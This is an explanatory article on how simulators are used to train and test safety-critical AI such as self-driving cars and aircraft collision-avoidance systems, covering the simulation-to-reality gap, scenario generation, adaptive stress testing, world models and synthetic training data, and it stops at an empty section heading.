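# Simulation-based development of safety-critical AI and the simulation-to-reality gap

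## What is simulation used for in safety-critical AI, and what is the reality gap?

An AI system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, surgical robots and insulin pumps that set their own doses. Developers train and test such systems in simulators, programs that calculate what would happen if the system acted in a given situation. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and engineers can repeat a rare situation as often as necessary, on many computers at once. But the calculation is approximate, so a system that looks safe in simulation can still fail in the real world. The simulation-to-reality gap, or reality gap, is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. The term goes back to evolutionary robotics in the 1990s.

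One example of a safety-critical AI system is a car that must brake for a pedestrian. It has a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), a neural network that detects people in the sensor data, planning software that decides when to brake, and brakes. The system under test may be the whole car or one part, such as the detector. A scenario describes the situation over time. In one scenario, the car approaches at 50 km/h on a wet street at dusk, and an adult steps out from behind a parked van.

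### Three uses of simulation

One use of simulation is to make training data. A program can render a hundred thousand street images with pedestrians, and labeling them takes almost no work because the program already stores every simulated person's position. If the rendered people look wrong, or if none of them uses a wheelchair, a detector trained on the images learns from a distorted sample. *Physical AI* (2026), a text on how robots learn, uses the term "distribution gap" for training that does not cover the objects and situations a robot encounters. Developers have a decent chance of catching this kind of error early, because they can test the detector on real photographs before it controls a car's brakes.

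Simulators also let developers train a control policy, the rule that turns what a system senses into actions, by trial and error. The policy acts, the simulator computes the result, and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and drone-racing policies trained in simulation that beat human champions. But training also strengthens behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, a policy that brakes at the last moment could hit someone on a real street, yet in training it will score as well as a cautious policy, or better if the score also rewards a short journey.

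The remaining use of simulation is to produce evidence for a decision to deploy. Here the simulator measures how safe the system is, which requires a different standard of accuracy from training. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, a training simulator need not copy reality exactly, since a sufficiently robust policy can work in both places. Training in exaggerated rain may even produce a better car. But if the rain in a test is too mild, the car looks safer than it is, and the decision to deploy is based on that error. The problem is worse when a developer trains and tests in the same simulator, because a policy that depends on tyres with too much grip will be tested on those same tyres and pass.

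### What a simulator contains

A driving simulator has to model the scene (road layout, light, weather), the actors (other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and their behaviour), the sensors, the vehicle's dynamics, and how long each step of sensing, computing and acting takes. Simulators for drones and legged robots need the same parts, but with aerodynamics or joints in place of tyres.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe most of this with two functions. A transition model T gives the next state of the world from the current state and the system's action. An observation model O gives the sensor readings in each state. The simulator approximates both, and either approximation can introduce errors. If the simulated car stops too quickly, the error is in T. If the simulated lidar returns a crisp outline of a pedestrian whose dark coat would absorb much of a real beam, the error is in O.

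Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing, and higher fidelity takes more computing time. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran a pedestrian-crossing scenario in two simulators, varying the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off. The detailed simulator, CARLA, generated lidar data for the driving software to interpret and computed the car's motion with rigid-body physics. The simple one gave the software the pedestrian's true position and computed the car's motion with a "bicycle model", which reduces a car to one front and one rear wheel. The simple simulator ran about 1.8 times faster, but it could not show a failure to detect the pedestrian because the software was given the pedestrian's position.

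A simple simulator can still be useful. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing practitioners at nine companies in six countries, who judged a simulator's fidelity by what it was used to test. In their view, a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unfit for testing perception.

Simulator timing is easy to overlook. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart in a fully virtual environment that could process only about 57 seconds of real-time data per minute. The lag accumulated and varied from run to run, so the tests were not repeatable. If results differed after a software change, engineers could not assume that the change was the cause.

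Simulators also differ in whether they respond to the system's actions. In an open-loop test, the system processes a fixed recording. Engineers can play a real video of a pedestrian to the detector and count the frames in which it finds her, but the video doesn't change if the software calls for braking. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. When the software brakes, the car slows, so the pedestrian gets closer more slowly, and hard braking tips the camera towards the road.

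Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car stops in time. But small inaccuracies grow in such a test, because each one alters the input to the next decision. *Physical AI* says more generally that closed-loop operation amplifies any kind of reality gap. Open-loop tests on real recordings use more authentic sensor data, but their results are less closely linked to whether the car would stop in time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, cites evidence that the two kinds of test can identify different inputs as causes of failure.

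### From model to public road

Few developers go straight from simulation to road tests. In-the-loop testing connects a model, software, hardware or a whole vehicle to a simulated environment, gradually replacing simulated parts with real ones. Track and road tests come last.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal about the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; the driving logic and its surroundings are both computational models | A braking rule that triggers too late |
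| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Programming faults, or a planner that reacts badly to a flickering detection |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the car's control computer | Processing delays and communication faults |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical car, facing partly or wholly virtual surroundings | How the brakes and body of the car respond |
| Proving ground | Car, sensors and road, with a dummy as the pedestrian | Sensor performance in controlled physical conditions |
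| Public road | Everything | Situations that nobody thought to script |

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the table's labels do not specify which components are real in a given experiment. A vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, may use the car's own camera with a virtual pedestrian added to the image, or bypass the camera. The survey therefore records separately whether the scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation and control computer are real or simulated. The order of the stages is also loose. According to Song and colleagues, practitioners go back to earlier stages as software and scenarios change, and they use the stages as complements because each shows something different. One interviewee described neural networks that behaved differently after engineers compressed them to fit the car's own computer, a difference that a test on a desktop machine would miss.

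After the virtual tests, Bloomfield's team put the golf cart on rollers in a laboratory and set up a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of it. Three problems appeared that had never occurred in the virtual environment. The cart rarely detected the vehicle ahead, its lidar missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot, and after a single braking instruction it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The detector often labelled the printed car a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. That error came at least partly from the laboratory setup, which used real hardware to remove some artificial conditions but introduced a new one.

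### Why driving alone is not enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a car would have to drive to put its safety beyond doubt by driving alone, without simulation.

Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile. The probability of n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, the test must be long enough that a car with exactly that rate would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

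(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small F the natural logarithm of 1 − F is about −F, so n ≈ 3/F. Equivalently, after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Human drivers in the United States in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

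This is the most favourable case. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and that reliably showing a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion. Less severe events require less driving because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a failure would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries.

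When the report came out, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. A large commercial fleet accumulates miles far faster, but its cars are already carrying passengers, so those miles come too late to inform the decision to deploy them. Road testing also exposes other people to the failures it is meant to find, and it tests only the version of the software that drove the miles. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a software change can require new evidence, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that verifying an improvement statistically would take many millions of miles.

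The calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, a safety researcher objects that every company takes precautions that justify some confidence before the driving begins, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The objection is fair, and counting this earlier confidence can reduce the number of miles needed. But the researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that what one can conclude from safe driving depends heavily on what one could justify beforehand. Much of that prior justification has to come from analysis, track tests and simulation.

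A safety case is the usual way to bring such evidence together. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. For the braking car, the top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe around pedestrians within its operational design domain (ODD), the road types, speeds and weather in which its makers intend it to operate. Narrower claims support this one, such as that the car detects pedestrians at dusk and that it stops in time on a wet road, and each has its own evidence. Where that evidence is a simulation, the safety case must also claim that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. Regulators have begun to write rules for judging whether it is.

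In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations require vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and require a safety case supported by simulation, closed-track testing and real-world driving. A safety case organises the argument for safety but does not settle how much safety is enough. One practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues builds such arguments as diagrams of claims and evidence, and still found it difficult to resolve what counts as "safe enough".

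### False confidence and false alarms

Researchers do not all draw the reality gap in the same place. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term broadly, for differences in observations, behaviour or system properties such as timing. Aljalbout and colleagues reserve it for differences between the simulated and the real environment, and give the name "performance gap" to the resulting difference in how well a policy does:

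performance gap = | average score in simulation − average score in reality |

The distinction is useful because one can be large while the other is small. A car that brakes very early may stop safely both in simulation and on the road, even if the simulated road has far too much grip. But the formula omits information that matters for a safety decision. It takes an absolute value, so a simulator that overstates the car's safety scores the same as one that understates it by the same amount. Averages can also hide disagreement. If the car fails in two of a hundred scenarios in simulation and in two different ones on the road, the gap in failure rates is zero even though the simulator gave the wrong result in four scenarios.

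Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where a simulation hides a failure that occurs in reality, from false alarms, where a failure occurs in simulation but not in reality. For example, a simulator may assume that a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The simulated car stops in about 12 metres, short of a pedestrian 16 metres ahead. If the real road is wet and allows only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 19 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. As a source of false alarms, Bloomfield and colleagues mention virtual worlds with unrealistically fast pedestrians. If a simulated car fails to avoid a pedestrian crossing the road at 60 km/h, the failure does not matter in reality because nobody moves that fast on foot.

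*The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) describes a contest for small robot cars that illustrates both the use of simulation and the reality gap. Most competitors developed their entries largely in simulation, but entries that followed the lane well in the simulator did not work on the real robots. The organisers also had a lane-following program that had worked since 2016 but performed badly in the simulator, so choosing by simulated score would have meant rejecting a program known to be robust.

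Sorokin and colleagues compared a simple simulator with a detailed one that stood in for reality. In the pedestrian scenario, they took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one. One in five failed, although a trained classifier had predicted that the two simulators would agree on these tests. False alarms were also common. Across the two driving systems in the study, fewer than one in ten of the failures in the simple simulator recurred in the detailed one. The paper's text and its footnote conflict on which error was more frequent, so the numbers are better evidence that both are common than of their relative frequency. They also don't measure how either simulator compares with a real street.

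False confidence is a greater risk to a safety case than false alarms, partly because engineers investigate failures but don't replay thousands of passes with the same care. An engineer who sees the simulated car hit a pedestrian will replay the run, check the settings and perhaps repeat the scenario on a track, which has a good chance of exposing a false alarm. A failure that the simulation misses stays in the evidence as a success, and the first sign of it may be a collision.

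False alarms still cause problems. Investigating faults in the simulator takes engineers' time away from faults in the car. An automated search for dangerous scenarios, which uses each result to choose the next test, can drift towards situations that are dangerous only in simulation. Developers may also change the car to fix a problem that does not exist, and a car that brakes hard for pedestrians who are not there endangers the driver behind. If most alarms turn out to be false, a team may start to ignore real ones.

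The safety researcher David Woods gave the name "Doyle's catch" to an older and more general form of this worry. Alderson and Doyle (2010) observed in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it relatively easy to "demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". They were writing about large technical networks, but the same applies to the braking car, which will stop every time if the road is dry, the light is good, the detector has no delay and one adult crosses at walking pace. They add that making something work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work reliably across real-world variations. A convincing demonstration can therefore come early in a project, when most of the engineering is still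 to do.

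## How do simulators produce hazardous scenarios and data?

Hazards are rare in ordinary driving. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, use one in a million as an illustrative figure for the share of driving data that carries useful information about safety. Hazards would be about as rare in a simulator that only copied normal traffic, so developers need ways to create them deliberately. They can rebuild real events, describe a type of event with a few variables, use an algorithm to search for failures, train simulated road users to behave as dangerously as real ones sometimes do, or generate the whole scene with a learned model.

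### Rebuilding recorded events

Reconstruction usually starts from a test vehicle's log, which records sensor data and the estimated position of each nearby road user several times a second. Engineers place the road, the car and the other road users in the simulator, replay the recorded movements, and check that the simulated event matches the log. They then vary the speeds, timings and positions to turn one real event into a set of related scenarios.

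Suppose a car travelling at 45 km/h logs a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 16 metres. If engineers raise its speed to 60 km/h in a simulator and change nothing else, it needs almost 26 metres to stop and hits her at about 12 km/h. If they keep the original speed but have her step out 15 metres ahead, it hits her at about 15 km/h. A few dozen such variations show how much margin the car had.

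Engineers can also start from a crash report, though it contains much less than a log. It may give the final positions of the vehicles, the damage, a sketch and some witness accounts. Engineers have to infer the speeds and paths, and several reconstructions may fit the same report. But there are a great many reports of crashes by human drivers, while a developer's own fleet may have few serious crashes to learn from.

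A reconstructed event is known to be possible because it happened, but the simulation becomes less realistic as it departs from the recording. A recorded van keeps to its recorded path even if the simulated car brakes earlier, so the van may hit the car from behind when a real driver would have slowed down. Sensor data has a similar problem because the car's cameras recorded the street from only one route. A common reconstruction technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images. In its announcement of the Waymo World Model, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) notes that purely reconstructive methods break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original, because the necessary observations are missing.

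### Scenarios built from variables

Developers can also describe a type of event without fixing its details. A cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, needs only a few numbers: the gap, the difference in speed and the time the lane change takes. For a pedestrian emerging into the road, the variables might be walking speed, angle to the road and distance from the car. Engineers set a range for each variable, and a program either steps through a grid of values or draws them at random. Drawing from distributions measured in real traffic produces mostly ordinary versions of the event, while a grid gives rare and common combinations equal weight. The program outputs a list of exact scenarios that anyone can rerun.

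Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) show in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* how quickly such a list grows. They built SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, in a commercial simulator and produced a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. To generate training and test images, they simulated a pedestrian crossing the road at four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances, which makes 280 scenarios. Crossings from the other side add another 280, and walks along the road add 56, for a total of 616. Running each of these with eight different simulated people brought the total to 4,928 scenarios for a very simple situation.

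Each additional variable with ten possible values multiplies the number of versions of a scenario by ten. With ten such variables, a scenario has ten billion versions, and simulating them all at one second each would take a computer more than 300 years. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention sampling plans such as Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of samples evenly over the variables' ranges. They add that exploring every combination remains infeasible when many variables interact.

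Pairwise testing reduces the number of scenarios by requiring only that every pair of values occur at least once, in the hope that most faults depend on only one or two variables. For the tests of the whole braking system, SMIRK's team defined six variables with three to six classes each, which give 2,430 combinations, and reduced these to 25 scenarios. The 25 scenarios cannot cover all pairs, although Borg and colleagues describe them as doing so. Six types of pedestrian and five walking directions already form 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them. Some combinations cannot lead to a collision, which may explain part of the shortfall. Still, only one of the 25 scenarios has the pedestrian coming straight towards the car, and it was one of the two that ended in a collision.

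Whatever sampling method engineers use, they have to choose the variables beforehand. All of SMIRK's pedestrians move in a straight line at constant speed, so no sample will include one who hesitates in the middle of the road and turns back.

### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, a grid wastes most of its runs on uneventful scenarios. A search uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. If the car misses the pedestrian by two metres in one run and by half a metre in another, the search next tries scenarios similar to the second. Engineers call this falsification when the goal is to find any run that violates a safety requirement.

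However, some violation almost always exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment, causing an unavoidable collision. Developers learn very little from finding such a case, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure.

The method divides a simulation into short time steps. At each step an algorithm, the learner, chooses the disturbances x, which are the things in the environment that could vary at random, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace. The simulator then computes the next state. A separate probability model, p(x | s), specifies how likely those disturbances were in the state s. The learner receives a reward according to three rules:

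- while the run continues: R = log p(x | s)
- if the run ends in a failure: R = R_E, a fixed bonus
- if the run ends without a failure: R = −d, where d is the miss distance

The learner uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error towards a higher total reward, to find sequences of disturbances that score well. It uses the miss distance to identify which harmless runs came close to failure. If the bonus for reaching a failure is large enough, the learner prioritizes that first. It can then raise its score only by finding a more probable route to a failure, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, if a collision depends on two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, those steps add 2 × ln 0.1, or about −4.6, to the score. If it depends on a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001, that step adds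 about −9.2. The learner will prefer the first collision if the runs are otherwise alike.

Lee and colleagues developed the method for aircraft. The United States Federal Aviation Administration was preparing ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system then in use. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The researchers had prototypes of ACAS X only as compiled programs that did not expose their internal state, so they let the learner choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, which determine the random values it draws. The learner could return to any earlier moment by replaying a sequence of seeds, then try a different continuation.

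In the main experiment, the learner influenced how two pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The starting positions came from a statistical model of radar data from across United States airspace. The search found a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of 100 encounters. This directed search was much more efficient at finding failures than ordinary random sampling, which found none in a separate comparison with equal computing time. The 18% is not a collision rate, because the team started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the learner then made the encounters more dangerous.

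The designers cared more about how the failures happened. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the advisory and the pilot's response, so an aircraft told to climb started from below the other one. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, conflicting coordination messages between pairs of aircraft led all three to receive the same instruction, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design problems.

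The same paper introduced a version that runs two systems in parallel and rewards the learner when only one fails. This is useful for checking whether a software update has introduced new weaknesses. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 cases where only ACAS X failed and 39 where only TCAS failed. In September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as TCAS's replacement.

The results of an adaptive stress test depend on the simulator and the probability model. In the aircraft study, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots complied perfectly after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft before any advisory, so Lee and colleagues judged that sudden swerves towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicted. When a search finds no failure, the result does not show whether no failure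 is reachable from that starting position or the search missed one.

Recent work mostly extends the method to harder settings. Sitorus and colleagues let a learner steer several ships at once against a ship with a collision-avoidance system. Their simulation combines models from different suppliers with hidden inner workings, so they gave the learner a memory of earlier observations. They also reduced its reward when it changed course abruptly, because turns too sharp for a real ship produce false alarms. The trained learner remained effective after the team replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

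*Dynasto* (2026) first trains an adversary to cause plausible failures on a simulated highway. It then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to find the starting positions from which that adversary is most effective. This revealed over 22% more kinds of failure than the methods it was compared with. Another way to save computing time is to predict the result of a test before running it. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses a fast approximate model, called a surrogate, to predict which scenarios the system under test will fail, and corrects the predictions as results come in. A poor initial surrogate may slow this method down in very complex systems.

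### Learned traffic

A stress test produces short episodes that end in a failure or a near miss. Developers also want continuous traffic in which a simulated car can drive for hours among road users who respond to it. To create this traffic, they record real traffic and train a model to predict what each road user will do next. Then they fill a simulated road with road users controlled by copies of that model. The simulator at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, uses recordings from sensor-equipped intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit.

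If a simulator models drivers accurately, they hardly ever crash, so dangerous situations remain rare. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, an influential 2023 *Nature* paper by Feng, Sun and colleagues at Michigan, addressed this by training the vehicles around the test car to create dangerous situations, using only the safety-critical moments of the driving data. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method discards the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light.

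Liu and Feng had set out the reasoning the year before. A neural network learns in small adjustments, and each adjustment is an average over n samples. If Xᵢ is the contribution of sample i, the usual estimate of the adjustment is

μ₁ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

Samples from uneventful driving contribute zero on average, but their individual contributions vary randomly, and there are so many of them that this noise drowns out the few informative samples. The alternative estimate μ₂ therefore uses the same sum as μ₁ but sets Xᵢ to zero whenever sample i is not safety-critical. Both estimates have the same expected value. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of μ₂ is never larger than that of μ₁ and that, under an independence assumption, it is at most ρ times the variance of μ₁, where ρ is the share of safety-critical samples. If that share is one in a million, leaving out the other samples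 reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million.

The Michigan team tested the approach with real automated cars on two closed tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Michigan Engineering reported that it reduced the test miles needed by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times. These figures measure how much faster an estimate of the crash rate stabilizes than it would if testers waited for the same events to occur in normal traffic. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simulated drivers match real ones and on a statistical correction for the extra danger.

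The difficult step is deciding which moments are safety-critical. Liu and Feng point out that a network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. The early part of a crash recording may carry no information, since nothing dangerous has happened yet. Bai, Yang and colleagues, including Feng, write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) that existing methods tend either to be too conservative or to overlook safety-critical events. If a method overlooks a type of danger, the training will leave it out as well.

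TeraSim, the Michigan group's follow-up, is an open-source traffic simulator. It defines each hazard by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower has a small chance of failing to react. The simulator adjusts these probabilities to match real crash statistics, and the learned method then decides when to make a hazard more likely.

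Because the traffic runs continuously, one hazard can lead to another. In a test of the open-source driving software Autoware, a vehicle cut in sharply and the Autoware car braked to a stop. It then pulled away so cautiously that the vehicle behind ran into it. A scripted cut-in test would probably have ended when the car stopped and been counted as a pass. Sun and colleagues also estimated that Autoware's crash rate was about 2,000 times that of an average human driver. In that experiment, the planning software received perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate excludes perception failures.

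*RiskFlow* (2026) aims to generate safety-critical traffic more efficiently while keeping it physically realistic. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) creates danger by changing where everyone is when the simulation begins, and leaves the drivers' behaviour alone. This approach has some appeal because an ordinary driver in an unlucky position is more believable than one who seems determined to crash.

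### World models

The traffic methods all produce positions and movements, so another program must compute what the car's cameras and lidar would register. A world model is a learned model that generates the sensor data directly. It starts from a scene, receives the car's action and produces the next set of images, so it can be used in closed-loop tests.

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a conference talk summary, Genie 3 runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the result in three ways:

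- Driving actions make the simulated car do something other than what a real car did, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
- Scene layouts set the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Written instructions change the weather or time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

A simulation can begin with a recorded drive and continue along a route the car never took. It can also begin with an ordinary dashcam video, which the model converts into the data Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The model avoids the visual breakdown of pure reconstructions, but it does so by inventing whatever the recording lacks.

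Waymo's main argument is that Genie 3 was trained on a large and diverse collection of videos, so it can depict things the company's cars have never encountered. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. These scenes are also the hardest to check. If no Waymo car has ever scanned an elephant, the company has no recording to compare with the generated lidar data. The announcement included example simulations but no benchmark results, so outsiders cannot judge how often the generated scenes are wrong, or whether the driving software reacts to them as it would to real ones.

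The carmaker Xiaomi has built a comparable system. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes generated camera views that feed Xiaomi's own driving software in closed-loop tests. It reports that the system performs competitively with earlier short-video generators on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, using 750 scenes for training and 150 for evaluation. On internal data, the system produced 45-second videos from seven cameras. These results help compare video generators, but a safety test needs more than convincing video, because the software must also brake at the same moment in the test as it would on the street.

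Long simulations are particularly difficult for world models. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these models often struggled to produce accurate behaviour and plausible vehicle motion, and that the errors became more common as a simulation went on. Waymo also says longer simulations are harder to keep stable, and has developed a more efficient variant of its model for them.

### Synthetic training data

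Any method that produces tests can also produce training data. A conventional simulator can label its images automatically and exactly to the pixel, whereas people who outline pedestrians by hand make mistakes with distant or half-hidden figures. A world model has no record of where objects are unless engineers supplied the layout, and labels taken from that layout are correct only if the model followed it.

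The more important benefit is that simulators can produce images nobody could responsibly take. A detector should learn what a child looks like when she runs into the road ten metres in front of the car. Photographs of that moment are rare, and staging one with a real child would be too dangerous. A simulator can show her at every distance and from every angle in a few seconds of computing time.

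Sun and colleagues describe synthetic data as a complement to real datasets. Real images contain the clutter, glare and sensor noise that simulators get wrong, while synthetic images can supply examples of rare events. But if all the dangerous examples in a mixed dataset are synthetic and all the harmless ones are real, a network can score well in training by recognising the look of rendered graphics, without learning anything about danger. Developers can guard against this by rendering ordinary scenes too, and by keeping a set of real images for testing.

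SMIRK uses no real images, and its unusually open documentation shows in detail what synthetic data can support. The system has a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network rejects the image if it differs too much from the training data. This filter, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, is meant to stop the car from braking hard for a traffic cone or a box. If the image passes and a few common-sense rules are also met, the car brakes with full force.

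The eight simulated people were six adults in casual or business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The team trained the detector on three of the adults and kept the others for testing. A separate company handled the final test data, in which a woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker appeared in almost equal numbers. Without the filter, the detector produced false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, above the permitted 0.1%. With the filter, the figure fell to 0.015%, and the system met all its requirements.

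However, the filter also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian, from 4,255 to 7,017 across all the final test data. The paper's breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that misses of the construction worker rose by 2,546, from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the child rose by 203 and misses of the woman by 13. The filter was intended to reject cones and boxes, and it probably rejected the construction worker because his clothes resembled nothing in the training images. His misses were still a small share of his images and well within the permitted limits. But a requirement that averages over all pedestrians can hide a weakness that affects one group, such as road workers, who spend more time in the road than most people.

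In the closed-loop tests, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and prevented a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes that stood in for harmless objects.

The safety case covers only the pedestrian-recognition component, in the simulator, within a deliberately minimal ODD: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. One of their lessons is that the harmless objects are the part of the synthetic data with the most limited validity. That makes sense because the objects along real roads have far more variety than the five shapes used in the simulator: spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

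### Hazards that no generator contains

SMIRK's team also made it a rule to define only test scenarios that they could script in their simulator, which was sensible for a demonstration project. In practice, every generator has a similar limit because it can only produce hazards that its variables, logs or training data can express. The search that tested ACAS X could not have found a failure caused by radar noise, since its disturbances did not include noise. A model trained on intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit has little basis for predicting how people drive on a mountain road in snow. World models can produce the widest range of hazards, but that range still depends on what people have filmed, and an engineer usually has to think of an unusual hazard, such as the elephant, before requesting it.

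More computing power does not remove this limit. A million more runs cover the same set of possibilities more thoroughly, which can make a test report look more complete than it is. To enlarge the set, developers need information from outside the simulator, such as incident reports, hazard workshops and physical tests. For example, hardly anyone would have listed the white space around a picture as a variable before the golf cart's detector mistook a printed car for a bed.

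## How do simulators differ from the real world?

Even when a simulator contains the right hazard, it can calculate the wrong outcome. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a pedestrian 14 metres ahead and begins to brake after a delay of 0.1 seconds. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, t is the delay, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the tyres grip the road. If the simulator sets μ to 0.9, a value for good dry asphalt, the car covers 1.4 metres before the brakes act and 10.9 metres while braking. It stops in about 12.3 metres, just short of the pedestrian. If the real road is wet and μ is 0.6, braking alone takes 16.4 metres. The car then needs about 17.8 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

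In this situation, the outcome changes at a friction coefficient of about 0.78. A simulator that assumes 0.9 predicts the correct outcome for a road at 0.80 but the wrong one for a road at 0.76, although its error is only slightly larger. Whether an error matters therefore depends on how close the test is to the boundary between a pass and a failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly argue that a better image may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the result near a braking threshold.

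A survey of 235 studies divides a test set-up into six components: scenario, actors, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer with its control software. Researchers have not studied them equally. Of the studies, 84 deal only with perception, 51 only with scenarios, 21 only with actuation and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. The other 64 cover several aspects or the whole system. These counts show how much research each component has received, but a component with few studies can still cause a collision.

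### The road and the people on it

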